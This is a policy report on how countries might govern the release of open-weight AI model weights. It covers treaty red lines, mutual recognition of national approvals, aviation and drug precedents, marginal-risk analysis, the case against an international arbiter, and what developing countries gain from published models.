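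A concludes that nobody has shown the model to be over the limit, and B replies that nobody has shown it to be under the limit either. A larger trial might settle this, but if the true rise were seven points, the institute would need about 3,000 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a rise of five. It would have to recruit, supervise and assess all of them before the 30 days ran out.

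The treaty could assign the burden of proof. In Beijing, IDAIS put that burden on developers, and under such a clause this trial alone would not be enough to permit publication. A could answer that the developer had also filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, and that the testers had spent more on modifying the model than any likely attacker would. B could reply that the filtering was incomplete and that a real attacker would spend more. Both institutes might be arguing in good faith from the same results.

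Each country applies the treaty at home, so A's interpretation prevails and the developer publishes the weights on day 30. B can protest, release its own analysis and warn its hospitals, but it could have done all of that without the treaty. It can now also accuse A of breaking a promise, but only countries that share B's reading of the evidence will believe it. The Beijing proposal to restrict market access would not help much either, because it relies on an audit of A's regulations, which might repeat the treaty word for word.

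The treaty would be more useful if the result were clear. If 60 volunteers had finished with the model's help, A would struggle to defend the release. The red line would then restrain a government that wanted to allow a release it knew was dangerous, though it does much less when a government believes the model is safe or can plausibly claim to.

A similar dispute could already arise over a real model, and nobody has the authority to settle it. The Global Call's example on cyberattacks covers agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Epoch found that the model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. A critic might say that Z.ai had crossed the kind of line it signed up to. Z.ai could answer that Firefox's developers already knew about these flaws, and that it had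 tested the model with security partners before publishing.

A treaty could settle disputes over releases in several ways. It could delay any release to which another member objects, but then every government could hold up its competitors' models. It could instead appoint a panel to rule on disputed results. That panel would be a small licensing agency for the hardest cases, with the same problems of control and speed. The Global Call's organisers want an independent body to oversee a future treaty, and suggest that one modelled on the IAEA could check compliance. They don't say whether its findings would be binding.

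Better science would narrow the disagreement without removing it. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a Tsinghua University commentary, proposes that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere work out together which capabilities to test and what evidence to require before a system is deployed. Dong also thinks it naive to expect verification to remove politics from the technology completely. A and B already have the same trial data but disagree about how much uncertainty to accept, and scientists cannot settle that for them.

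### Whether a clear norm needs a court

Defenders of red lines reply that governments often respect a clear norm even when no court can enforce it. Governments share an interest in avoiding disaster, and one that breaks a widely accepted rule may lose the trust of others. The Global Call's organisers cite several precedents. Two of them, on human cloning and biological weapons, had no inspection body, so they are a fair test of this claim.

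The norm against cloning babies has held. In 2005, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning, and nobody has since shown that they produced a cloned child. The declaration may be only part of the reason, because the procedure would be dangerous and few people have a strong reason to attempt it. A breach would also be easy to recognise, since a genetic test could show whether a child was a clone. The declaration did not settle the harder question of cloning embryos for research. Britain and China, which both allowed such research, voted against the declaration and kept their own rules.

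The ban on biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly continued a large weapons programme after it took effect in 1975. In 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The convention allowed members to complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto action there. The dispute continued until 1992, when Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

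A release of model weights resembles both cases. Like the birth of a cloned child, it would be hard to deny once public, so A could not run a secret programme of open releases. But A could dispute that the model was dangerous, just as the cause of the anthrax deaths was disputed. B would know exactly what A had allowed but could not prove that the treaty forbade it.

Treaty drafters could avoid part of this problem by forbidding an act that everyone can observe. For example, they could ban developers from publishing the weights of a large model until they had run an agreed trial on a copy without its protections, sent the results to every member and waited 90 days. Other countries could easily see whether a developer had skipped a step. B would get the evidence and three months to prepare, which is the main benefit the London signatories expect from delay. But A would still decide whether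 to allow the release after the 90 days.

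## The case for national approvals that other countries recognise

Even with an agreed trial and a 90-day wait, A would make the final decision about its own developer's model. Supporters of mutual recognition accept this and try to make A's decision reliable enough for other countries to adopt. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's inspection, test or approval as its own. Governments have long done this for drug factories and aircraft.

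### Certifying the regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed version for AI. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and leave companies and individual models to national regulators. To get a certificate, a country would have to write the international standards into its own law and show that its regulator could enforce them.

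The proposal borrows from three bodies that already assess governments: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) calls these somewhat more intrusive than bodies that only set standards, because they monitor whether governments adopt the rules and sometimes monitor enforcement too.

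The certificate would matter because members would ban imports of goods made using AI from an uncertified country anywhere in the supply chain. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries, as Belfield suggests too. Under most treaties, members have to find the political will to punish an offender, and each would prefer to leave that to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest giving certificates only to countries whose laws already contain the trade bans. Punishment would then be the default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate.

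Aviation already works partly in this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground any airline. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against ICAO's standards and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country fails. China and the EU have related policies. An airline that wants to fly to those markets therefore needs a competent regulator at home.

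In one version of the AI standards, national regulators would license AI companies, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and the development and deployment of any model above a compute threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP. A company's licence would depend partly on following official guidance about sharing models, and regulators would require protection against unauthorised copying of weights. Trager and colleagues don't specify when a developer may deliberately publish weights. Members could add a rule on this, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council may want one, because the proposal lists access to open models among the ways smaller actors could threaten them.

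The IAIO would take less power from governments than the agencies that MIRI proposes. A developer would show its training methods to its own government's regulator, so rival countries would have fewer chances to learn them. Countries too small to run a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, points out that a few major countries could start without the rest. Some evidence also supports the reliance on trade. A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, cited in the longer report, found that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims.

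Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that export rules would have to develop further to handle it. They also warn that the automatic trade bans could break down if one or two large markets left. The scheme excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

### What drug regulators accept from one another

Medicines are a limited precedent for recognising other countries' approvals of AI models. A regulator reviews each medicine before it goes on sale, but the EU and the United States recognise each other's factory inspections, not each other's approvals. If French inspectors find that a plant near Lyon follows good manufacturing practice, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can use their report instead of sending its own team. Each side still decides for itself whether the drug works and whether its benefits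 outweigh its risks.

Even mutual recognition of drug plant inspections took the EU and the United States two decades. They signed an agreement in May 1998, and it took effect that December. Its annex on medicines gave regulators three years to establish that their inspection systems were equivalent, but they didn't finish. Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections in 2012, and the two sides began a new round of assessments in 2014. A revised annex took effect in November 2017, when the FDA recognised the inspectorates of only eight EU countries. The FDA added the last of the EU's 28 members in July 2019. The revised annex initially left out vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma, and either side may still inspect a plant itself.

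Shared technical standards save drug companies duplicated work. Since 1990, regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States have written these standards together, through what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. In 2000 they agreed on a common format for applications, so a company can send much the same evidence to several regulators.

A regulator can also choose to rely on another's review. Since January 2024, Britain's regulator has offered a faster procedure for medicines that certain foreign regulators have already approved. The target is 60 or 110 days, though the regulator can still refuse a medicine.

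Regulators sometimes reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it cleared protein deposits from patients' brains. That December the European Medicines Agency recommended refusal after reviewing the same two main trials, which had given conflicting results on whether patients benefited. Both decisions could stand because Americans who took the drug put no Europeans at risk. Two countries that disagree about releasing an open-weight model can't both enforce their decisions, because weights released in one can be downloaded in the other.

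### What happened with the 737 MAX

Countries rely on each other's approvals much more in aviation. The Chicago Convention, signed in 1944 and in effect since 1947, requires each member to recognise the airworthiness certificates of aircraft registered in other member countries if the issuing country applied standards at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. Trager and colleagues quote a Chinese law with the same condition.

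That certificate covers a single aircraft. Countries handle approvals of new designs mainly through bilateral agreements. The EU and the United States signed theirs in June 2008, and it took effect in May 2011. When the FAA approves a new Boeing design, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) still issues its own approval, but it relies on much of the FAA's technical work. The two agencies accept some parts and minor changes without another review. Each side keeps the right to act immediately against a safety risk.

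Regulators used that freedom in 2019. New software on Boeing's 737 MAX could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. The FAA approved the design in March 2017, and EASA followed later that month.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA orders new instructions for pilots, and the aircraft stays in service. |
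| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people. |
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the aircraft. The FAA tells other regulators that it is still airworthy. |
| 12 March 2019 | Britain and EASA ground it. The FAA says it has found no basis for doing so. |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada grounds it, followed later that day by the United States. |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA allows it to return to service, once airlines have made the required changes. |
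| 27 January 2021 | EASA allows it to return after a review of its own. |
| 2 December 2021 | China sets out the changes it requires before flights can resume. |

An audit of the FAA in 2016 would probably not have prevented the crashes, because the agency was one of the most respected regulators in the world and its mistake concerned one system on one aircraft. In October 2019, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that the FAA had received fragmented information about the software and had not assessed it adequately. A certificate from the IAIO would have the same weakness, since a generally competent regulator can still approve a dangerous model.

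Other countries could protect their own passengers because an aircraft has to enter a country's airspace to fly there. EASA grounded the 737 MAX while the FAA still considered it safe, and didn't need American consent. Britain had also acted alone in 2015, when it stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian charter flight crashed. Grounding also works as a recall. Airlines parked nearly 400 MAX aircraft until engineers had fixed the fault.

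### What the AI security institutes do together

Mutual recognition of AI tests would probably begin with the government institutes that run them. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

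The members have run several joint tests. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that their experts met every week and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long the answers could be. They could then discuss how these choices had affected the results. The exercise was a trial of methods and did not affect the model's release, because Meta had already published the weights that July.

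Later exercises involved more members and harder subjects. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same three countries led another on AI agents, which are systems that can plan a task and use tools to carry it out. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

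The network finished its first guide to good practice in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators on how to choose existing tests, run them consistently and bring out a model's full ability. It does not cover attempts to break a model's built-in protections, tests of agents, trials of how much a model helps a human user, or how to interpret results. A and B would need to agree on all of these to settle a dispute about misuse. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

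No member has publicly agreed to treat another's results as binding, and the network cannot approve or block a release. Other industries have gone further. Trager and colleagues note that the International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs testing schemes for electrical goods, bars participating countries from repeating each other's tests, partly to stop them from using extra tests for political ends. The AI institutes are more like the drug regulators of the early 1990s, who were still working out what evidence to ask for. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would give institutes far more power by letting them order a pause in development.

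### Recognition and veto in the disputed release

Suppose A and B have joined the IAIO and also agreed to recognise each other's approvals of AI models unless they see a serious risk. A's regulator approves the developer's model, which is due for publication in 30 days. B's regulator sees a serious cyber risk and refuses to recognise the approval.

B can now keep the model out of its own market, which would protect its patients if the main danger were bad medical advice from an approved product. But B is worried about criminals who download the weights elsewhere, and they don't need to sell anything in B or get its regulator's permission.

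B could also complain to the IAIO, but A's regulator might well pass another audit, as it might under Belfield's scheme. The threat of losing a certificate would work better against a country that let developers publish without any review, because that country could avoid the trade bans by setting up a proper regulator.

If A did lose its certificate, members would have to stop importing products that contained its AI. But the weights would already be public, so a company elsewhere could fine-tune the model, rename it and build it into a product made in a certified country. Trager and colleagues point to techniques for marking digital files and tracing where they came from, but a company that wanted to avoid the ban would have good reason to remove the marks.

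Under a recognition agreement, country A's approval counts in country B. To protect itself, B also needs its refusal to count in A. A developer would then need both regulators' approval to release the weights, so each country could veto the other's releases. Governments would give up much more under this mutual veto than under recognition, because a foreign regulator could stop their companies from publishing. A government that recognises a foreign inspection gives up the chance to repeat it, and can usually change its mind.

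The proposal leaves the content of the IAIO's standards open, so the members could include a mutual veto in them. If country A then ignored country B's refusal, A would lose its certificate and, with it, some of its trade. That would give A a reason to comply before publication, when complying would still help. But A would have to accept the veto when it joined, knowing that B might use it against A's most successful companies.

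A mutual veto would make dangerous releases rarer and mistaken refusals more common. If ten governments each have a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, as in the earlier example, all ten would have to make that mistake about the same model before anyone could publish it. But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless model, the chance that at least one will block it is up to 40%, by the same arithmetic as before.

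The EU has tried to limit this problem for medicines that companies sell in several member states. A member state must normally recognise another's approval, but it can object if it sees a potential serious risk to public health. The countries involved then have 60 days to agree. If they fail, a committee of the European Medicines Agency gives its opinion, and the European Commission makes a decision that binds them all. So governments that recognise each other's approvals of individual medicines also have an arbiter for their disputes. A similar rule for model weights would give the hardest release decisions to an international body, which national approvals were supposed to make unnecessary. Developers would also have to wait well beyond the planned 30 days in these cases.

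### Shared tests and early notice

Mutual recognition could still prevent some disputes from reaching that point, because testers often disagree about how to run a test. Suppose A's institute gives the model one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks, and the model completes 10. B's institute allows ten attempts at each task and counts a task as complete if any attempt succeeds. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, B's institute will report about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). The two governments might spend weeks arguing about a gap that a shared testing procedure would have removed.

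NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring rules to compare models, but it is more flexible about prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may understate what another can do. A and B could therefore agree on scoring rules while letting each institute look for the model's best performance. For an open-weight release, they should give most weight to the higher score, since an attacker can use whichever method works best.

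A duty to notify would help with the timing. Once the developer chose a release date, A would have to tell every member, share its results and let their institutes test the model too. Secrecy is usually a serious obstacle to foreign testing, but less so here because the developer plans to give everyone the weights within a month. The other institutes would only have to keep their copies secure until then. A would have to answer B's findings in writing before it approved the release. If B found an attack that A's testers missed, A might change its mind, or the developer might agree to wait while companies fixed the weakness.

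Governments already accept a similar duty in trade. Members of the World Trade Organization notify one another of many planned product rules, normally allow 60 days for comments, and must take those comments into account. They can then adopt the rule. Nearly 30 countries have also backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), which cites Finland's foreign ministry.

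Sharing the tests would be harder. Scale AI worked with CAISSI to build DualChem, a chemistry test with 600 expert-written questions. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that developers must not see such questions in advance, because models can learn a widely shared test without getting better at chemistry. Some questions could also help someone build a weapon. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute recommends being open about methods but withholding sensitive details. Country A might then have to take country B's score largely on trust.

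A and B would also need to trust whoever ran the tests. Outside evaluators often sign contracts with the companies whose models they test. A California legislator who wrote two of the state's new laws on AI evaluators told Jefferson Public Radio that this can create a conflict of interest. Government institutes avoid that problem, but B might suspect A's institute of favouring A's own companies.

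The science of evaluation is also weak. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the IAIO proposal, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. In her view, results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a larger system and then to several agents working together. Two institutes could follow the same procedure and both misjudge how attackers will use the model.

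Even with perfect tests, A and B could disagree about how much risk to accept. Shared results would make that disagreement clearer, and a month's notice would let B fix some of its systems before the release. But the notice would have to come from the countries whose developers publish the most capable open-weight models. If governments ran the scheme through the present network, China would have no duty to notify anyone about a release by Z.ai or DeepSeek.

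## The case against any international arbiter

Even a duty to give early notice would require country A's government to answer country B before approving a release. Opponents of an international arbiter do not want any foreign government to have that kind of claim on the decision. Most of them are arguing about American law and say little about international bodies. But a worldwide veto would have all the faults they see in a national ban, and users could not avoid it by using a foreign model.

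The best-known recent statement of their case is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to American policymakers. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other firms had signed it by 24 July 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. Google and OpenAI signed within days, which left Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

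### Who opposes all limits, and who opposes only foreign ones

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, comes closest to opposing every limit. It argues in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that the main danger is the loss of "innovation and liberty" if the government restricts open models or favours closed ones.

Microsoft and the other signatories are slightly more open to limits on release. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they reject a prohibition and ask the US government to avoid "premature restrictions". They want protections tied to demonstrated harms. That rule is reasonable for a product a company can recall, but model weights may not be shown to cause harm until millions of people have downloaded them.

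Others accept national conditions on release. The Manhattan Institute wants American laboratories to publish capable models on a predictable schedule, but only after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. In exchange, the laboratories would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. Someone could support this plan and still oppose an international arbiter, but someone who opposes all limits has to oppose the national evaluation too.

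### How much a release adds

Attackers already have search engines, hacking tools and many published models, so a new release may add little to the danger. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a six-step test of this added danger, which they call marginal risk. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis.

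The marginal risk depended heavily on the threat. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long used other tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models, many of which could run on a laptop or phone, had made these much easier to produce. By January 2025 there was "high-level consensus" that governments and companies should judge openness by marginal risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

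OpenAI used similar reasoning when it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that even a version of gpt-oss trained for misuse did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company considered below its high-risk level. That version might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models, but would not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

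The table applies the six steps to the disputed release, with invented scores. Testers have removed the built-in protections from both open-weight models.

| Step | A similar model is already public | No similar model is public |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat | Criminals attack hospitals and power companies in B | The same |
| Measure the existing risk | The best public model completes 30 of 100 test attacks | The best public model completes 12 |
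| List existing defences | B's hospitals have begun to prepare for attacks of this strength | They have prepared only for weaker attacks |
| Estimate what the release adds | The new model completes 32, a gain of 2 | The new model completes 32, a gain of 20 |
| Ask how easily defenders can adapt | They can extend work already under way | They have 30 days to start |
| State the assumptions | Attackers can afford to run the public model | Attackers cannot get the same help from a closed model |

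If a similar model is already public, a veto would do B little good. Criminals would use the older model and complete almost as many attacks, while B's own companies would lose a slightly better tool. An agency that blocked such releases would use its authority for very small gains in safety.

The same test supports B when no similar model is public, because the release would give attackers something they could not get before. A's developer might reply that closed models also complete 32 of the attacks, but the release could still help criminals who cannot use those models freely. If, for example, they can complete only 25 attacks with a closed service before the provider notices and cuts them off, the release adds seven. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed service is safe, since users sometimes get around its protections. B would need data from the provider to know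 how often this happens.

The choice of comparison also affects the rules that Tse and colleagues propose, which would base scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release well below their level would need only a simplified evaluation and community oversight, one that equals it would need standardised tests, and one that exceeds it would need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit. The first open model to match the best closed models would therefore need only standardised tests, however far it exceeded every other public model.

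Supporters of limits can fairly reply that small increases add up, as in the earlier red-line example, where five releases each stayed under the limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same warning.

The releases don't have to come from the same country. If C's developer publishes a slightly stronger model, A's next model will look less risky by comparison, and A's approval then helps the next developer in C. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem among companies. At least six, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had safety policies that took rivals' models into account, which in practice might let them weaken their own precautions after a rival did. The paper points out that no airline could expect a regulator to accept lower safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

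Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call OpenAI's baseline for gpt-oss "a moving target" that the company set without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. One remedy would be to measure every release against the models available on a fixed date, but countries would have to agree on the date, and a government acting alone could not make the others use it.

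The evidence on marginal risk, meaning the added risk of open models over closed ones, is also thin. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as still unclear. The low estimate of this risk for software flaws dates from 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws. They also assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. In a later test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, which puts that assumption in doubt, although this was a researchers' test and not a crime. Özcan and colleagues add that nobody should take the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

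### A gatekeeper's friends

An international body that blocked the release of strong open models could concentrate power in the companies that sell closed ones and in the governments that controlled the body's votes.

Microsoft and the other signatories argue that relying on a few closed models would weaken competition and create "single points of failure", where a breach or hidden flaw at one provider could affect every customer. Kapoor and colleagues compare this risk with the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which exposed a huge number of computers because so many used similar processors. They also object that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, whereas other developers can choose differently when the weights are public.

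The second danger is regulatory capture, in which companies turn the rules that govern them to their own advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who raise it, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). More than 200 startups warned the administration in a letter on 22 July 2026 that restrictions on foreign models could create a monopoly among AI giants, as The Indian Express reported in *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also warns that a few dominant providers could win policies that keep new competitors out.

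These warnings concern Washington, but companies would gain even more from capturing a global agency. A company that persuaded one council could keep a competitor's model out of every member state. A large company with offices in every major capital could lobby that council more easily than startups and universities could.

Many people who make this argument have money at stake. Open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of large laboratories, as The Straits Times noted in *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Closed-model companies have the opposite interest, and critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the risks to protect its business. OpenAI signed the letter but, according to The Decoder, continued to lobby against open weights. These interests partly offset each other, and a profit motive does not make either side's argument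 wrong.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter on 27 July. He said the company had never sought a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants governments to require the same safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and to exempt weaker models made by startups and universities. The same tests might still restrict open models more, because a closed model that failed could return to the market with better filters, while an open one might have to stay private.

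Leaving developers in charge also concentrates power. Anyone can use a published model, but the company alone decided to expose other people to the risk. It can also stop publishing whenever that suits its business. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open models are unlikely to reduce a few companies' control of chips and computing, and that few organisations can afford to train a large model. The Manhattan Institute's bargain would address this more directly by obliging companies to keep publishing.

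### What defenders and researchers would lose

The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. A hospital in B could use the new model to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

Closed models can fail defenders when they urgently need help, as happened when Hugging Face investigated its break-in. According to Brookings, the models' protections failed to distinguish analyzing an attack from launching one. Kapoor and colleagues had identified the underlying problem two years earlier. Security work routinely involves searching software for flaws, so a provider often can't tell from a request whether the user means to fix a flaw or exploit it.

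Researchers also object that some work on how models function requires the weights themselves, and that scientists can't repeat others' experiments on closed models after companies retire them, as they regularly do. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's safety claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees that someone is more likely to find a harmful flaw when more people examine a model, but adds that attackers can study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

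Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example, in the post published by Anthropic, is biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw in days. The argument that wide access helps defenders is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, and one rule for both would probably be a mistake.

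Even in cybersecurity, an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a hospital has to deal with all of them. Having the model would not give B's hospitals the staff to install the fixes. Tse and colleagues say the net effect depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers gain access to new capabilities.

They also suggest a compromise in which vetted researchers, auditors and other approved users could get the model without a public release. In the disputed case, B's hospitals could have the weights several months before criminals did. Opponents can fairly ask who would choose the approved users, since a small company under attack cannot wait for its application to be approved. But a delay of a few months would usually harm research less than a permanent ban, because most experiments do not need the newest model.

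### Whose voters and whose courts

A decision to block a release takes something away from the developer and everyone who would have used the model. In a democracy, voters can replace a government that makes such decisions badly, and the developer may be able to ask a court to overturn them. If an international council blocked the release, voters in the developer's country could not remove the council's other members, even if their own government had voted against the decision. The developer might also have no court to go to.

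*Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report on open weights by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, warned of international standards that conflict with "U.S. values and commercial interests". It did not discuss a council with a veto, but the objection would apply more strongly to one, because a binding refusal leaves a government less freedom than a standard does.

Patients in country B, however, would bear part of the risk and cannot vote in country A's elections. The accountability argument works well for choices that affect only the country making them, but supporters of an arbiter say releasing open weights affects other countries too. The argument also applies poorly to China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open models and whose national leaders don't face competitive elections.

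Even in democracies, national control is not always open to scrutiny. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that, as of October 2026, the Trump administration had still not published its framework for vetting advanced models. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Voters and judges can do little about rules they cannot read. An international agency could have the same fault, but its founding treaty could require it to publish its reasons and allow appeals, and national parliaments could refuse to ratify a treaty without those requirements.

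A national veto also cannot protect a country from foreign releases. In the earlier example, ten countries each had one dangerous model and a 5% chance of wrongly approving it, so the chance that at least one model would be released was about 40%. If B's regulator became perfect and the other nine stayed the same, that chance would fall only to about 37% (1 − 0.95^9).

B could try to keep the other nine models out. NTIA recognised that a country that bans open weights would have to block foreign websites that host them, which could divide the internet. Blocking would still not stop criminals. Amodei makes a similar point about a proposed American ban on Chinese models, arguing that legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

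People who accept national limits but reject an international arbiter still have to explain what a country should do when another releases a model's weights. Amodei answers that safety tests "would need to be global", including in China, and he thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible. He does not say who should decide if two governments interpret the same test result differently.

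## What developing countries stand to gain and lose

The governments of A and B can each test the disputed model, but most developing countries have neither a developer near the frontier nor an institute that can examine other countries' models. They import AI and could lose from either decision. If an arbiter blocks the release, their hospitals and schools go without a model they could have downloaded for free. If A allows a dangerous release, criminals can use the model against developing countries' networks, which are often worse defended than B's.

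### What a published model lets a country do

A country that starts from published weights avoids almost all the cost of training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token (a token is a word or part of one). Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 6.3×10^24 operations. A university that trained the finished model on another 10 billion tokens of Swahili would need 4.2×10^21 operations, or 1/1,500 as many. If a rented H100 chip performs 4×10^14 operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the university would pay about $9,000 for computing. Meta's original run would cost about $13 million at the same rate. Staff, text and failed attempts would cost extra in both cases.

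Many governments have backed projects that build on open weights. The Sovereign AI Index, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed projects outside the United States and China, in both rich and poor countries. In January 2026 it listed 50 language-model projects, 40 of which disclosed how they were building their models. Of those, 17 trained from scratch, 19 started from open weights and four did both, according to consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter post by one of the Index's authors. The 23 projects that used open weights reported 36 uses of base models in total, since some used more than one. Meta's Llama was used 14 times, models from the French company Mistral seven times, Google's Gemma six times and Alibaba's Qwen five times.

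Chile's Latam-GPT and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI both use Llama. Uganda's Sunflower, made by the non-profit Sunbird AI, uses Qwen and covers 31 Ugandan languages, most of which are too small a market to interest a foreign company. Only one project in the Index used Qwen before 2025, but a new project adopted it in every quarter of that year. One of these was K2-Think in the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner.

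A country can also run a model with released weights on its own machines if the model is small enough. The smaller version of Sunflower has 14 billion weights, which take up about 7 gigabytes in compressed form and fit on a good gaming computer. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights and needs a server with several of the best chips. A country without such servers has to rent them, often abroad, where a foreign company can still cut off its access.

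Countries that import models also release weights. Of the 50 projects, consensusdrift counts 43 that have released weights in some form or announced that they will. An international body would therefore need a rule for small changes to models that are already public. If the rule counted the computation used to train the original model, the Swahili project would need the same approval as a frontier laboratory. The ISIA draft treaty avoids this by counting further training separately, and the Swahili project's training run falls well below the treaty's limit.

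### Two supply shocks in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's built-in protections, a flaw the company considered minor.

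India was especially exposed because it is Anthropic's second-largest market and some of its government agencies and companies had recently received Mythos for cyber defence, as Rediff reported in *Anthropic suspends access to AI models globally*. Neehar Pathare, head of the Indian security company 63SATS Cybertech, said businesses would have to go back to older tools and manual code reviews, and would need weeks instead of hours to fix flaws. Pankit Desai of Sequretek, another security company, thought the loss of Fable 5 hardly mattered but called the loss of Mythos 5 a setback. An official said India would raise the matter through diplomatic channels, according to Das and Aryan's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (2026).

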